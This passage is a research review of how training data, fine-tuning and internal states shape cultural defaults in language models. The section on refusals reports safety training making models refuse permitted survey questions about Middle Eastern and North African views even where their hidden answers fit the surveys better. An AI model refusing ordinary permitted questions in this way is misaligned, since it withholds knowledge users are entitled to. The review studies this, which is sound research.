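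People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Three annotators labelled a sample in each of seven languages or scripts, and Sahu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha for the cultural labels ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between Command A and the human majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. These figures are for a choice among seven labels, and the annotators might have agreed more on whether an item is cultural at all. Even a lot of labelling error would not explain a gap as large as the one between CulturaX and OpenThoughts, but it might explain the difference between 12 and 18 per cent.

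In most languages, annotators agreed much more on places. India is the most common place in the cultural items of both CulturaX and Dolci. In CulturaX, this may be because Sahu and colleagues took about the same number of documents from each language other than English, and India has many languages. They sampled Dolci at random, leaving out some technical material. If frequent mentions of a country were enough to teach a model that country's values, assistants trained on such data should lean towards India, but the surveys in earlier sections did not find this.

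### Selecting cultural examples or labelling them

Sahu and colleagues then used their labels in two experiments on training Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. They took 50,000 English prompts from Dolci and translated them into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the finished assistant on only the 15 per cent of examples that had cultural content. In the second, they started from the model before post-training and fine-tuned it on all the examples, once with the labels attached and once without. The table shows the accuracy of each starting point and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

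| Test | Finished assistant | Further training on cultural examples | Fine-tuned on all examples | Same examples with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |

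Further training on the cultural examples hardly changed the norms score and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. Adding labels to the full set raised the norms score by 8 points without lowering the mathematics score.

The labels appeared both after the prompt and before the answer. Sahu and colleagues removed the prompt labels from half the examples and dropped other labels at random, so the model had to learn to fill them in. When later asked about manners in Egypt, it can write labels for the subject and place before answering. On the mixture account, the labels help the model connect a cue with the text that fits it. The small fall in everyday knowledge is consistent with this, because labels can help a model use what it knows without teaching it anything new.

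The two experiments started from different models, so their final norms scores, 71.0 and 73.4, are closer than their gains of +0.2 and +8.0. It is also unclear whether the cultural labels produced the larger gain, because the model received labels for subject, task, language and place at the same time. A version with only the place labels might have done as well.

The first experiment is also not a good test of whether cultural text helps, because its examples were translations of English prompts, which added languages but not necessarily traditions. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier projects got better results with data collected specifically for its cultural content. The norms test covers what is acceptable in particular countries, so a gain on it shows that a model is better at switching between countries' norms, not that its default has changed.

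### Training on survey answers

A developer could also train a model directly on a population's survey answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) with Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese one. They tested the models on a single question from the World Values Survey, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 types of person, defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education.

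To compare the answers with those of real people, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |H(*k*) − M(*k*)|, summed over *k* = 1 to 9

Here H(*k*) is the share of people who answered *k* or lower, and M(*k*) is the same share for the model. If half of a group answered 1, the other half answered 10, and the model always answered 5, the answers would have to move 4.5 points on average, so the distance would be 4.5 / 9 = 0.5.

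Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five groups that each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They then fine-tuned each model on its five groups' most common answers to 236 survey questions that did not concern religion, a total of 1,180 training examples per model. Fine-tuning Bielik took under 15 minutes. The table shows the change in average distance on the question about God. A minus sign means that the model moved closer to people's real answers.

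| People | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups in the training data | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik's improvement extended to a question that was not in its training data. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the model learned "transferable cultural patterns" from the Americans' other answers. But the improvement did not extend to other Americans. Bielik's answers moved closer to those of six groups and further from those of six others.

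A simpler explanation is that Bielik learned to give higher numbers. For American men aged 30 to 49 with medium education, it had answered 5 about 90 per cent of the time, while the most common human answer was 10. Higher answers would bring it closer to many Americans and Slovaks and further from Chinese respondents, 52 per cent of whom answered 1, and Bielik's fit did change in this way.

Qwen's results also favour the simpler explanation. It was trained on answers from Chinese groups, so learning their outlook should have made it rate God as less important. Instead, it gave even higher ratings after training for the Chinese group it already matched worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen was too small to learn from the examples, or that its earlier preference training made it harder to change. They could test the simpler explanation by training Bielik on Chinese answers, or on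 American answers shuffled between questions. If Bielik still matched Americans better on the God question after this training, the content of the answers would not be the cause.

The average over all groups outside the training data did not change significantly for either model, which hid these opposite effects. The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American before fine-tuning and all Chinese afterwards. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this shift.

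A baseline figure for a third model, Google's Gemma 3, also has a problem. The paper reports that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group, yet its average distance from the Chinese groups was only 0.20. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would be at least (7 − 2.8) / 9, or 0.47, away from them. Gemma was not used in the fine-tuning, so this does not affect the changes in the table.

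Czolgowski and Iyasele also describe an experiment by Jinnai that separates language from content. A model fine-tuned on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms did better than one fine-tuned on Japanese text that reflected Western norms. This gives developers who want to represent Japanese morality a reason to consider a text's norms before its language.

### Adding a second language

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been trained on text about most of the world. To study exposure from the beginning, researchers have to train models from scratch. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with 40 small models of 310 million parameters each. They trained some only on English and the others on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

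Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the second language changed how a model represents English concepts. A model represents each concept as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Two models can arrange concepts in the same way but have different numbers because one arrangement is rotated. The researchers therefore found the rotation that best matched the two models on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where each of 1,000 other concepts, such as *wedding dress*, fell along 50 contrasts, such as white to red or individualism to collectivism.

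For each contrast, they averaged the difference between the two models' positions over all the concepts. Models that learn from the same kind of text also differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers. The researchers measured that variation between English-only models and subtracted it:

excess difference = (English-only model vs bilingual model) − (average between English-only models)

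They made this comparison in four ways because a bilingual model may also differ in the amount of English in its training data or the length of its training. Each training step covers about 33,000 tokens.

| What the two models had in common | Steps, English-only model | Steps, bilingual model | Median excess difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 1,500 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 |
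| Amount of English, different documents | 1,500 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.18 |
| Total training, same documents | 3,000 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 |
| Total training, different documents | 3,000 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.32 |

The typical excess was above zero in all four comparisons, although some languages had wide margins of error. The difference appeared by the first checkpoint, after 500 steps, and was largest in the models' middle layers. Its direction depended on the language, so the same concept could move towards red in one bilingual model and towards white in another.

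Neither way of matching the models fully isolates the effect of the second language. When both models had trained on the same amount of English, the bilingual one had trained for twice as long. When both had trained for the same time, the bilingual one had trained on half as much English. The excess was two to three times as large in the second case, so the smaller amount of English probably explains part of it.

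The size of the change also depends on the measure. When the researchers compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours in the two models, the average excess was only 0.015, about as large as its standard deviation. The bilingual models seem to have shifted concepts along the chosen contrasts while leaving most of them among the same neighbours.

These results support one premise of the contact account, that learning one group's text changes what a model does with another's. They are not evidence of different values or better judgment, because Mukherjee and colleagues measured only the models' internal representations, not text they wrote. A model could place *family* closer to *collective* and still tell the child abroad to stay there. The results for single languages are also uncertain because each bilingual condition had only one training run.

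The experiment also cannot separate the effects of a language from those of its speakers' traditions. French grammar and the patterns of which French words occur together could move English concepts even if every French document were translated from English. Training another set of models on text translated from English would show how much of the change comes from the language alone.

### Stereotypes with one language or five

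An older experiment used larger models and tested what they choose. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five models on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and a sixth on equal parts of all five. Each model had about 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 52 billion tokens.

They used two tests of stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which fits a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. It measures how often a model assigns that sentence the higher probability, which should ideally be half the time. BBQ consists of questions about short scenes. In one scene, a white man and a Black woman have a minor car accident and start shouting at each other in the road. The question is who stayed in the car. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is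 that nobody can tell. Other BBQ scenes do contain the answer.

The multilingual model came closer to the ideal score on CrowS-Pairs in every language and had higher overall accuracy on BBQ. Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual training reduces bias. But accuracy on BBQ rose only for the ambiguous scenes and fell for the scenes that contained the answer. The researchers suggest that the mix of languages made the model more cautious.

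The multilingual model may also have had weaker reading comprehension. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, it scored between 27 and 30 per cent depending on the language, and the single-language models scored between 32 and 35. Guessing would score 25, so none of the models did well. A model that couldn't tell the two sentences of a CrowS-Pairs item apart would prefer each of them half the time, which is a perfect score for bias. This makes the multilingual model's lower bias hard to interpret.

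The fixed amount of text probably caused the weaker reading. The multilingual model saw about 10 billion tokens of each language, a fifth as much as the matching single-language model. Its lower bias in German could come from reading four other languages or from reading less German. A German-only model trained on 10 billion tokens would separate these explanations. If it also had less bias, the other languages would not be the reason.

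The tests came from the United States, and Nie and colleagues translated them by machine. A Spanish speaker who checked 58 of the translated CrowS-Pairs sentences found no stereotype in 16 of them. As the researchers point out, all five languages are European and their speakers share many stereotypes. The experiment therefore included less cultural variety than one might expect from five languages.

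More recent work has not settled the matter. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, which reviewed related studies in 2026, reports that stereotypes vary between languages without a single pattern and that experiments on reducing them in several languages are still scarce. Even a clear reduction would not answer the question about defaults, because a model can avoid stereotypes about every group and still give individualist advice to all of them.

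### When a frequent word is not frequent exposure

The mixture account measures exposure by the amount of text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found a case where this goes wrong. They extended CAMeL, the Arabic benchmark of names, dishes and places, to 58,086 items in both Arabic and English. They gave models short texts and asked them to pick out the item, such as the dish that someone had cooked. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

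| Type of item | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 81% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Women's names | 63% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| Sports clubs | 69% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| Food | 84% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Drinks | 83% | 78% | 99% | 98% |

In Arabic, the model was much worse with Arab places and women's names than with Western ones, but better with Arab drinks. In English, the large gaps almost disappeared. A general preference for Western things, or ignorance of Arab ones, should have shown up in both languages.

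Naous and Xu looked for the cause in mC4, a public collection of web text they used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Accuracy was highest for items that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times. It was lower for very rare items, and in Arabic it also fell sharply for items that appeared more than a million times.

Many of these very frequent items are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish *makloube* also means "flipped", and one place name also means "proposed". For common place names with a second meaning, even the largest models reached only about 70 per cent, compared with nearly 90 per cent for those without one. Western names written in Arabic script rarely have a second meaning, so they are easier to recognise.

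The word *makloube* also means "flipped", so a search of the training data counts every flipped car and flipped page, and a million matches may include few mentions of the dish. The word counts may therefore have overstated how much text there was about Arab food and places, so the models did not necessarily fail despite having plenty of it.

Naous and Xu found that models did worse with Arab items that are also common words in Persian, Urdu or other languages that use the Arabic script. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Persian word for "weight". The models also did worst with names that they store as a single token, and those with the largest Arabic vocabularies store more names that way. Adding Persian training text or enlarging a model's Arabic vocabulary could therefore make it worse at recognising Arab places. This evidence is only correlational, because Naous and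 Xu compared existing models and did not train new ones with different data.

Their findings also suggest that ambiguous words, rather than a cultural preference, may explain some of the earlier CAMeL results, in which models often assigned higher probabilities to Western words in Arabic posts. Ambiguity is less likely to explain the Western lean in surveys and advice, where the model does not have to recognise a rare name.

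### Whose views the text contains

Even text that a model reads correctly may represent only some of the people who speak its language. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, July 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, which Sahu and colleagues also sampled, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

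To test the effect of state media in training data, researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on it, then compared the model's answers about Chinese politics with those of a version without the extra training. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model trained on state media gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when asked in Chinese, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. The researchers also ran the experiment with general web text from CulturaX for comparison, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the paper.

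This experiment gives the clearest evidence in this section that the content of pretraining text can change what a model says. However, the 80 per cent figure shows only how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. The extra documents also came at the end of pretraining, where they may have had more influence than if they had been mixed into trillions of words from the start.

The researchers found signs of the same influence in commercial models. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free, but language made little difference where the press was freer. This pattern across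 countries is a correlation, and companies' rules could contribute to it, but the experiment with Llama 2 shows that training text is a plausible cause.

The study gives developers who want to represent Chinese traditions a reason to be wary of measuring variety by language. Adding Chinese text also adds the views of whoever was able to publish it. Sahu and colleagues' labels would not show whose views a text expresses, since an official article about a festival and a family's account of it could get the same label. Other collections are slanted too. For example, English text about ageing parents may come largely from advice columnists and companies that sell care, and much less from the parents.

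Waight and colleagues studied opinions about governments, a narrower subject than family ethics. Their questions also named the subject of the added text. A model trained on an article that praises a leader can draw on it fairly directly when asked about that leader. Their study doesn't show whether adding a few thousand memoirs by Chinese daughters would change the advice a model gives to someone who hasn't mentioned China.

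### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained the same model with and without data from several value traditions, post-trained both versions, and then asked them questions with no cultural cue. Nie et al. and Mukherjee et al. varied the languages and stopped before post-training. Sahu et al. changed only the fine-tuning data, as did Czolgowski and Iyasele.

Four versions of a model would be enough to separate the effect of traditions from the effect of languages. All four would start from the same mix of text and receive the same amount of extra text about family life.

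| | Extra text in English | Extra text in several languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual English-language sources** | More of the same text | The same text in translation |
| **Writers from several traditions** | Their writing in translation | Their original writing |

The versions' advice should differ between the rows if traditions matter, and between the columns if languages matter. Original writing and translations also differ in style, so the researchers would need good translators. They would also have to train each version several times to measure chance variation.

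They would test every version before and after post-training, because the countries that the OLMo models named changed most during supervised fine-tuning. The questions would include the one about ageing parents, asked in English without naming a country. Readers from each tradition could then record the advice and the reasons given for it. A reading comprehension test would show whether a version had a weaker default or had only become worse at understanding the question.

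Cost is the main obstacle. Models as small as those of Mukherjee and colleagues are cheap enough to train dozens of times, but they cannot give advice worth scoring, and even Nie and colleagues' larger models could barely answer reading questions. A compromise would be to continue pretraining an open model such as Olmo 3, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. The model's original training data would already include text from every large tradition, so the experiment would measure the effect of additional exposure to a tradition rather than first exposure.

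Developers could compare the results before and after post-training to decide which stage of training to change. Suppose that before post-training, the version with original writing from several traditions mentioned duties to parents more often than the others, but afterwards it gave the same career-first advice as they did. The extra text would have had an effect that didn't last through post-training, so developers would next change the example answers in the fine-tuning data.

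## Inside the model: cultural knowledge that is present but not used

A model may tell the child abroad to put their career first because it never learned what filial duty requires of them, or because it learned this but doesn't use it when answering. The advice is the same in both cases, so some researchers look for the difference in the model's internal states.

### What researchers can read from internal states

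A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers. It updates these lists through a series of layers, usually a few dozen, and uses the last list to assign a probability to every possible next token. The intermediate lists are the model's internal states, and anyone who has the model's files can record them.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something, such as a country, from the language model's internal states. If the probe works on new examples, the states contain that information, but the language model may not use it.

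Another tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to a state from an earlier layer. This gives only a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there, because the earlier layers were not trained to feed directly into that step.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its internal states and see whether the answer changes. They can copy a state from one prompt into another (activation patching), add a fixed list of numbers to a state to push the answers in one direction (steering), or block its access to part of the prompt. Careful researchers also make a similar change somewhere irrelevant, because any damage to a model can alter its answers.

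Companies don't release the weights of their leading assistants, so most of this research uses open models with between 1 and 35 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

### Gods that models recognise but cannot name

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 open models on mythology. They listed who fills each of 27 roles, such as supreme sky god, in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Mesopotamian.

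Three tests used the resulting 270 names. In the first, the model read a sentence that gave a name and its role but no tradition, and the test was whether a probe could identify the tradition from the model's internal states. In the second, the model chose the right name from the ten that fill the same role in different traditions. In the third, it had to supply the name. Guessing would score about 10 per cent in the first two tests.

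| Model | Probe identifies the tradition | Model picks the name | Model supplies the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the traditions well internally but fail when they turn their internal states into words. Larger models in the same family had a smaller gap between the first and last columns, but the gap remained in every family.

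However, the probe has to identify the tradition from a name, while the model has to find the name from the tradition. Many people could guess that Ukko is Finnish without being able to name the Finnish sky god. A program given only the spelling of each name identified the tradition 60 per cent of the time. A probe can also miss information that a model has. Gemma 4 31B picked the right name far more often than the probe identified the tradition.

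The errors also look more like failed recall than suppressed knowledge. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time. If the model knew the right name but kept replacing it with a famous one such as Zeus, its errors should have been more consistent. The multiple-choice test did show some confusion of this kind, as 49 per cent of the wrong answers about Roman gods were the Greek counterpart.

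The researchers also copied states between prompts about different traditions. Copying a state from the last quarter of the layers changed which name the model preferred more often than copying one from earlier layers, so those late states affect the answer. But copying a state from just before the output is close to copying the answer itself, so it can't show where the recall failed.

Language affected which names the models could recall. Recall of Greek gods was 24 percentage points higher in English than in modern Greek, and recall of Egyptian gods was 18 points higher in English than in Arabic. For the Chinese and Finnish traditions, recall was higher in Chinese and Finnish than in English, by 7 and 6 points respectively. These last two gaps are barely larger than the 4-point difference for Mesopotamian gods, where both sets of questions were in English. Still, counting a name as recalled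 if the model gave it in either language raised the total by 8 points, so the models recalled some names in only one language.

### An American default in the states

A model could know the names of all the gods without knowing how people in Finland or China expect one another to behave. *The Culture Within* tests expected behaviour, using norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site. The researchers had a language model turn these norms into 9,261 scenarios. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The documented norm for Indonesia is to set the gift aside and open it later.

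Three models responded to each scenario by choosing between two options and by giving advice in their own words. Two other models judged whether the written advice matched the documented norm, and their judgments agreed with those of human annotators about 86 per cent of the time. Each cell in the table gives the share of responses that matched the norm, first for the choices and then for the written advice.

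| Prompt includes | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 70% / 44% | 78% / 40% | 76% / 52% |
| Country | 76% / 58% | 84% / 63% | 87% / 75% |
| Country and true norm | 93% / 93% | 98% / 93% | 98% / 96% |
| Country and false norm | 36% / 18% | 29% / 16% | 44% / 43% |

With the country named, the models chose the documented behaviour from two options far more often than they produced it in open-ended advice, but a random choice between two options is right half the time. If Llama could reliably identify the norm in 51 per cent of the scenarios and picked at random in the rest, it would score about 76 per cent. The same calculation gives 67 per cent for Gemma and 75 per cent for Qwen, close to the rates at which they produced the documented behaviour in their advice. The correction is crude, because open-ended advice can also match by luck and the judges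 had a separate label for partial matches. Even so, much of the gap between recognising a norm and producing it could come from the two-option format.

The evidence for a default is stronger. When the prompt named no country, the free advice fitted five Anglophone countries 22 to 26 points better than the rest. Naming the country reduced that gap to 7 to 9 points.

The researchers then recorded each model's internal state just before it began each answer, with and without the sentence that named the country, and measured how far that sentence moved the state. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, and naming other Anglophone countries also moved it less than naming most countries did. The models therefore already behaved much as if the prompt had said "United States". Naming a country improved the advice more when it moved the state further, with correlations between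 0.49 and 0.65.

A country's name might change the model's internal states less because the name is very familiar, even if that country isn't the model's default. Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the link between movement in the states and improvement remained when the researchers left out the Anglophone countries (0.40 to 0.59). But all the prompts were in English, so the same test in Hindi or Chinese might point to a different country.

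The choice of reference work could have widened the gap in the advice. A guide for Australian readers would tend to describe mainly the customs that would surprise them, so its norms for Indonesia may differ from Anglophone habits more often than daily life there does. This problem affects the movement of the states less, because the researchers measured it without scoring any answers. Both results rest on the assumption that a country has one norm, although a family in Jakarta and one in rural Papua may treat gifts differently.

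If a model has local knowledge that it doesn't use, changing its internal states should make it use some of that knowledge. Veselovsky and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 9B. They took the average state for questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", subtracted the average for questions without it, and added the difference to the model's states while it answered other prompts. This steering raised the share of local answers from 43 to 80 per cent when the model chose between an American city and a local one, and from 61 to 74 per cent for first names. Naming the country in the prompt worked better, giving 100 per cent for cities and 91 per cent for first names.

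A steering vector made only from questions about first names also improved answers about cities, so it must encode something more general than a list of names. It might encode only "not American", because every question had one American option. But the researchers got a similar improvement from a vector averaged over several cultures when the options came from different countries, which is evidence against that explanation. Stories generated with steering were more varied and less stereotyped than stories from prompts that named the country.

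A small cue may be enough to bring out local knowledge. Veselovsky and colleagues found that starting a prompt with one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap between naming the country and relying on the language to imply it.

### When the prompt states a false norm

A sentence in the prompt can also override what a model knows about a country. *The Culture Within* added a false norm after the country's name, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. This reduced the share of advice that matched the country's actual norms by 32 to 47 points, to below the share when the prompt named no country.

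Later parts of a model take in information from earlier words through links called attention. The researchers cut the links to the false norm. The share of matching advice rose from 18 to 58 per cent in Llama and from 14 to 67 per cent in Gemma, about the same as when the prompt omitted the norm. Cutting the links in only four of Llama's 32 layers or six of Gemma's 48 produced most of this effect. Cutting links to other parts of the prompt did not help.

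Blocking the false norm restored the correct answer mainly when the model already had the relevant cultural knowledge. In scenarios that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, it gave the right advice 26 per cent of the time with the false norm present and 89 per cent with the norm blocked. In scenarios it had got wrong, blocking raised the figure only from 7 to 14 per cent. Gemma showed the same pattern, as did Qwen when the researchers overwrote the norm's states instead of blocking it.

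Blocking every link to a sentence is almost the same as deleting it, so it is unsurprising that the earlier answer returned. This shows that the model still had the knowledge, but not that the knowledge was active while the model wrote the wrong advice. The researchers looked for signs of a conflict between the norm and the country in the models' internal states, and tested whether those signs predicted which false norms a model would resist. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.58 for Llama and Gemma and 0.73 for Qwen. The two smaller models therefore had little internal conflict over the false norm.

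The advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the norm. The table shows how often the advice still matched the documented norm when the prompt included a false one.

| How the prompt presents the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| With no source | 18% | 15% | 48% |
| As hearsay | 31% | 45% | 86% |
| Before the country's name | 39% | 44% | 81% |
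| Followed by the user's doubt | 43% | 60% | 91% |

Relying on a guide rather than memory is often sensible, and a user's description of a custom may be more accurate than the Cultural Atlas's. The risk of relying on wrong information is greater when an assistant searches the web, because a wrong page then looks like a source.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on example answers for 67 countries and kept eight others for testing. Examples that only named the country improved the advice for that kind of prompt, but made the models follow false norms even more often. Adding answers that corrected a false norm raised the rate of matching advice to between 85 and 93 per cent for prompts that stated one. The rate was just as high for the eight countries outside the training data, so the models had learned how to treat a stated norm, not only facts about particular places.

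However, when the stated norm was true, advice that matched it fell by 5 to 7 points. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. They report results only for prompts that name the country, so it is unclear whether the training changed the American default.

### Answers held back by refusals

A model that refuses a question also leaves its knowledge unused. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studied refusals across 26 models, 864 survey questions and 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It identified 29 questions that safety training was likely to target, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

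Even when a model refuses to answer, it gives each answer option some probability. Suppose it is almost certain to begin with "I cannot", but gives options 1, 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 per cent. Rescaled to add up to 100, these become 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so the average hidden answer is 2. If a country's people average 2.3, the hidden answer is 0.3 points away on a scale with a 3-point range, and its score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

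Zahraei and colleagues use "suppression" for failures in which the model often refuses but its hidden answers fit the survey better than the answers it gives freely. They use "representational bias" for failures in which the model answers readily but its answers differ from the survey. They classified 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as suppression and 9 as representational bias, and found no serious problem with the rest.

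On the sensitive questions, hidden answers scored 0.718 on average and freely given answers 0.690, a difference of about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The method may favour the hidden answers, because it averages them over all the options but scores a free answer by the one option the model chose. An average tends to fall closer to a national average than a single choice does. But if this were the only cause, the moderately sensitive questions should have shown the same advantage, and they did not. Comparisons of whole distributions also favoured the hidden answers. When the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the difference in average scores did not extend to the added questions, so the effect seems confined to a few topics.

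The evidence that training causes the refusals comes from comparing copies of a model at different stages of training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused 9 per cent of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19 per cent after preference training and 36 per cent after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were no less accurate at the end than at the start. Each stage also trains a model on much besides safety, so repeating preference training without the safety examples would be a cleaner test.

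Changing the states could switch the refusals on and off. The researchers moved the refusal rate from 0 to 100 per cent by steering along a direction associated with refusal. In another test, they copied states from prompts about a country the model would discuss into prompts about one it would not, and the refusal disappeared in 42 of 48 cases. That test covered only eight of the sensitive questions in a single model. The researchers had less success finding one internal feature behind the refusals. Removing a promising feature from Tulu 3 8B shifted the hidden answers in the expected direction in 16 of 30 runs, and they found no clear equivalent in Olmo or Llama.

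Asking the model how an average person from a country would respond, instead of telling it to be that person, reduced refusals and brought its answers closer to the national average. It also made the answers less varied than real opinion. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions only slightly more often than harmless ones and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive ones, so heavy suppression is not inevitable.

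The advice to the child abroad more closely resembles representational bias. Suppression can't explain it, because a model that recommends staying has not refused to answer. Most of those nine questions concern gender equality, and the models answered them readily, but their answers differed from those of the people surveyed. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would correct this, but they have not tested that prediction.

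### Countries that run together

The same study shows that models' answers can hide differences between countries that share a language. The survey data show real differences among the 14 Arabic-speaking countries studied, and each prompt named one of them. When the prompts were in English, the models still gave the same answer for all 14 on 46.5 per cent of the questions. In Arabic, the figure rose to 66.5 per cent. On a plot of the models' answers to native-language prompts, the 14 countries formed a single cluster, while Iran and Turkey, whose prompts were in Persian and Turkish, stood apart.

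Some identical answers are unavoidable, because a model that must answer in whole numbers can't express the difference between national averages of 3.1 and 3.4. This limit applies equally in English, so it doesn't explain the increase.

One possible reason is that the models merge Arabic-speaking countries internally. In three models, the researchers found internal features that identified Arabic prompts well, with a score of about 0.77 out of 1, but no feature identified a single country with a score above 0.21. ALLaM, a model with Arabic-specific training, showed much less of this merging. Training on more text from Arabic speakers may therefore help a model distinguish their countries, but the evidence is weak because ALLaM is only one model and differs from the others in many other ways.

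Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, looked for similar merging among 14 countries and regions. They asked three small models everyday questions, such as where Greeks like to spend a holiday, and copied the state behind each answer into a second prompt that made the model produce a list of related items. They then measured how distinctive each item was for each culture:

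distinctiveness = (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

An item has zero distinctiveness if it comes up no more often than expected. The cultural flattening score from China to South Korea is the sum of the distinctiveness for China of every item that is also distinctive for South Korea.

Suppose China, South Korea and Greece each produce 100 items, and one board game comes up 12 times for China, 9 times for South Korea and never for Greece. The expected count is 7 for each. The game's distinctiveness is 25/7, or 3.6, for China and 4/7, or 0.6, for South Korea, so it adds 3.6 to the score from China to South Korea and 0.6 to the score in the other direction.

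The scores were high from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Some of this overlap may be accurate, because neighbouring countries do share games and food. A shared item counts as flattening only if it is wrong for one of the countries, which the score does not measure.

Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had low scores as target cultures, meaning the cultures whose distinctive items the researchers looked for elsewhere. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of these cultures, which left little overlap to appear. Because the score is a sum rather than a proportion, a culture with few distinctive items gets a low score almost automatically. A developer who optimized for a low score could therefore improve the result by removing a model's knowledge of Ethiopia.

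Yu and colleagues also report a bias towards Western cultures, based on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options came from other cultures. Llama chose the option from a well-documented culture 19 per cent of the time and each of the other wrong options 18 per cent of the time on average. For Qwen, the figures were 20 and 16 per cent. The test therefore shows a slight preference for well-documented cultures, which need not be Western, since the group contains Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico as well as Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

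### Whether models work through English

A model's answers might lean towards English-speaking countries because it converts every question into English before answering. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found the first evidence of such a step in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They gave it tasks such as translating the French word *fleur* into Chinese and applied the logit lens at each layer. The middle layers favoured the English word "flower", and the Chinese word took over only in the last few. They proposed that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to those of other languages, rather than that the model translates into English.

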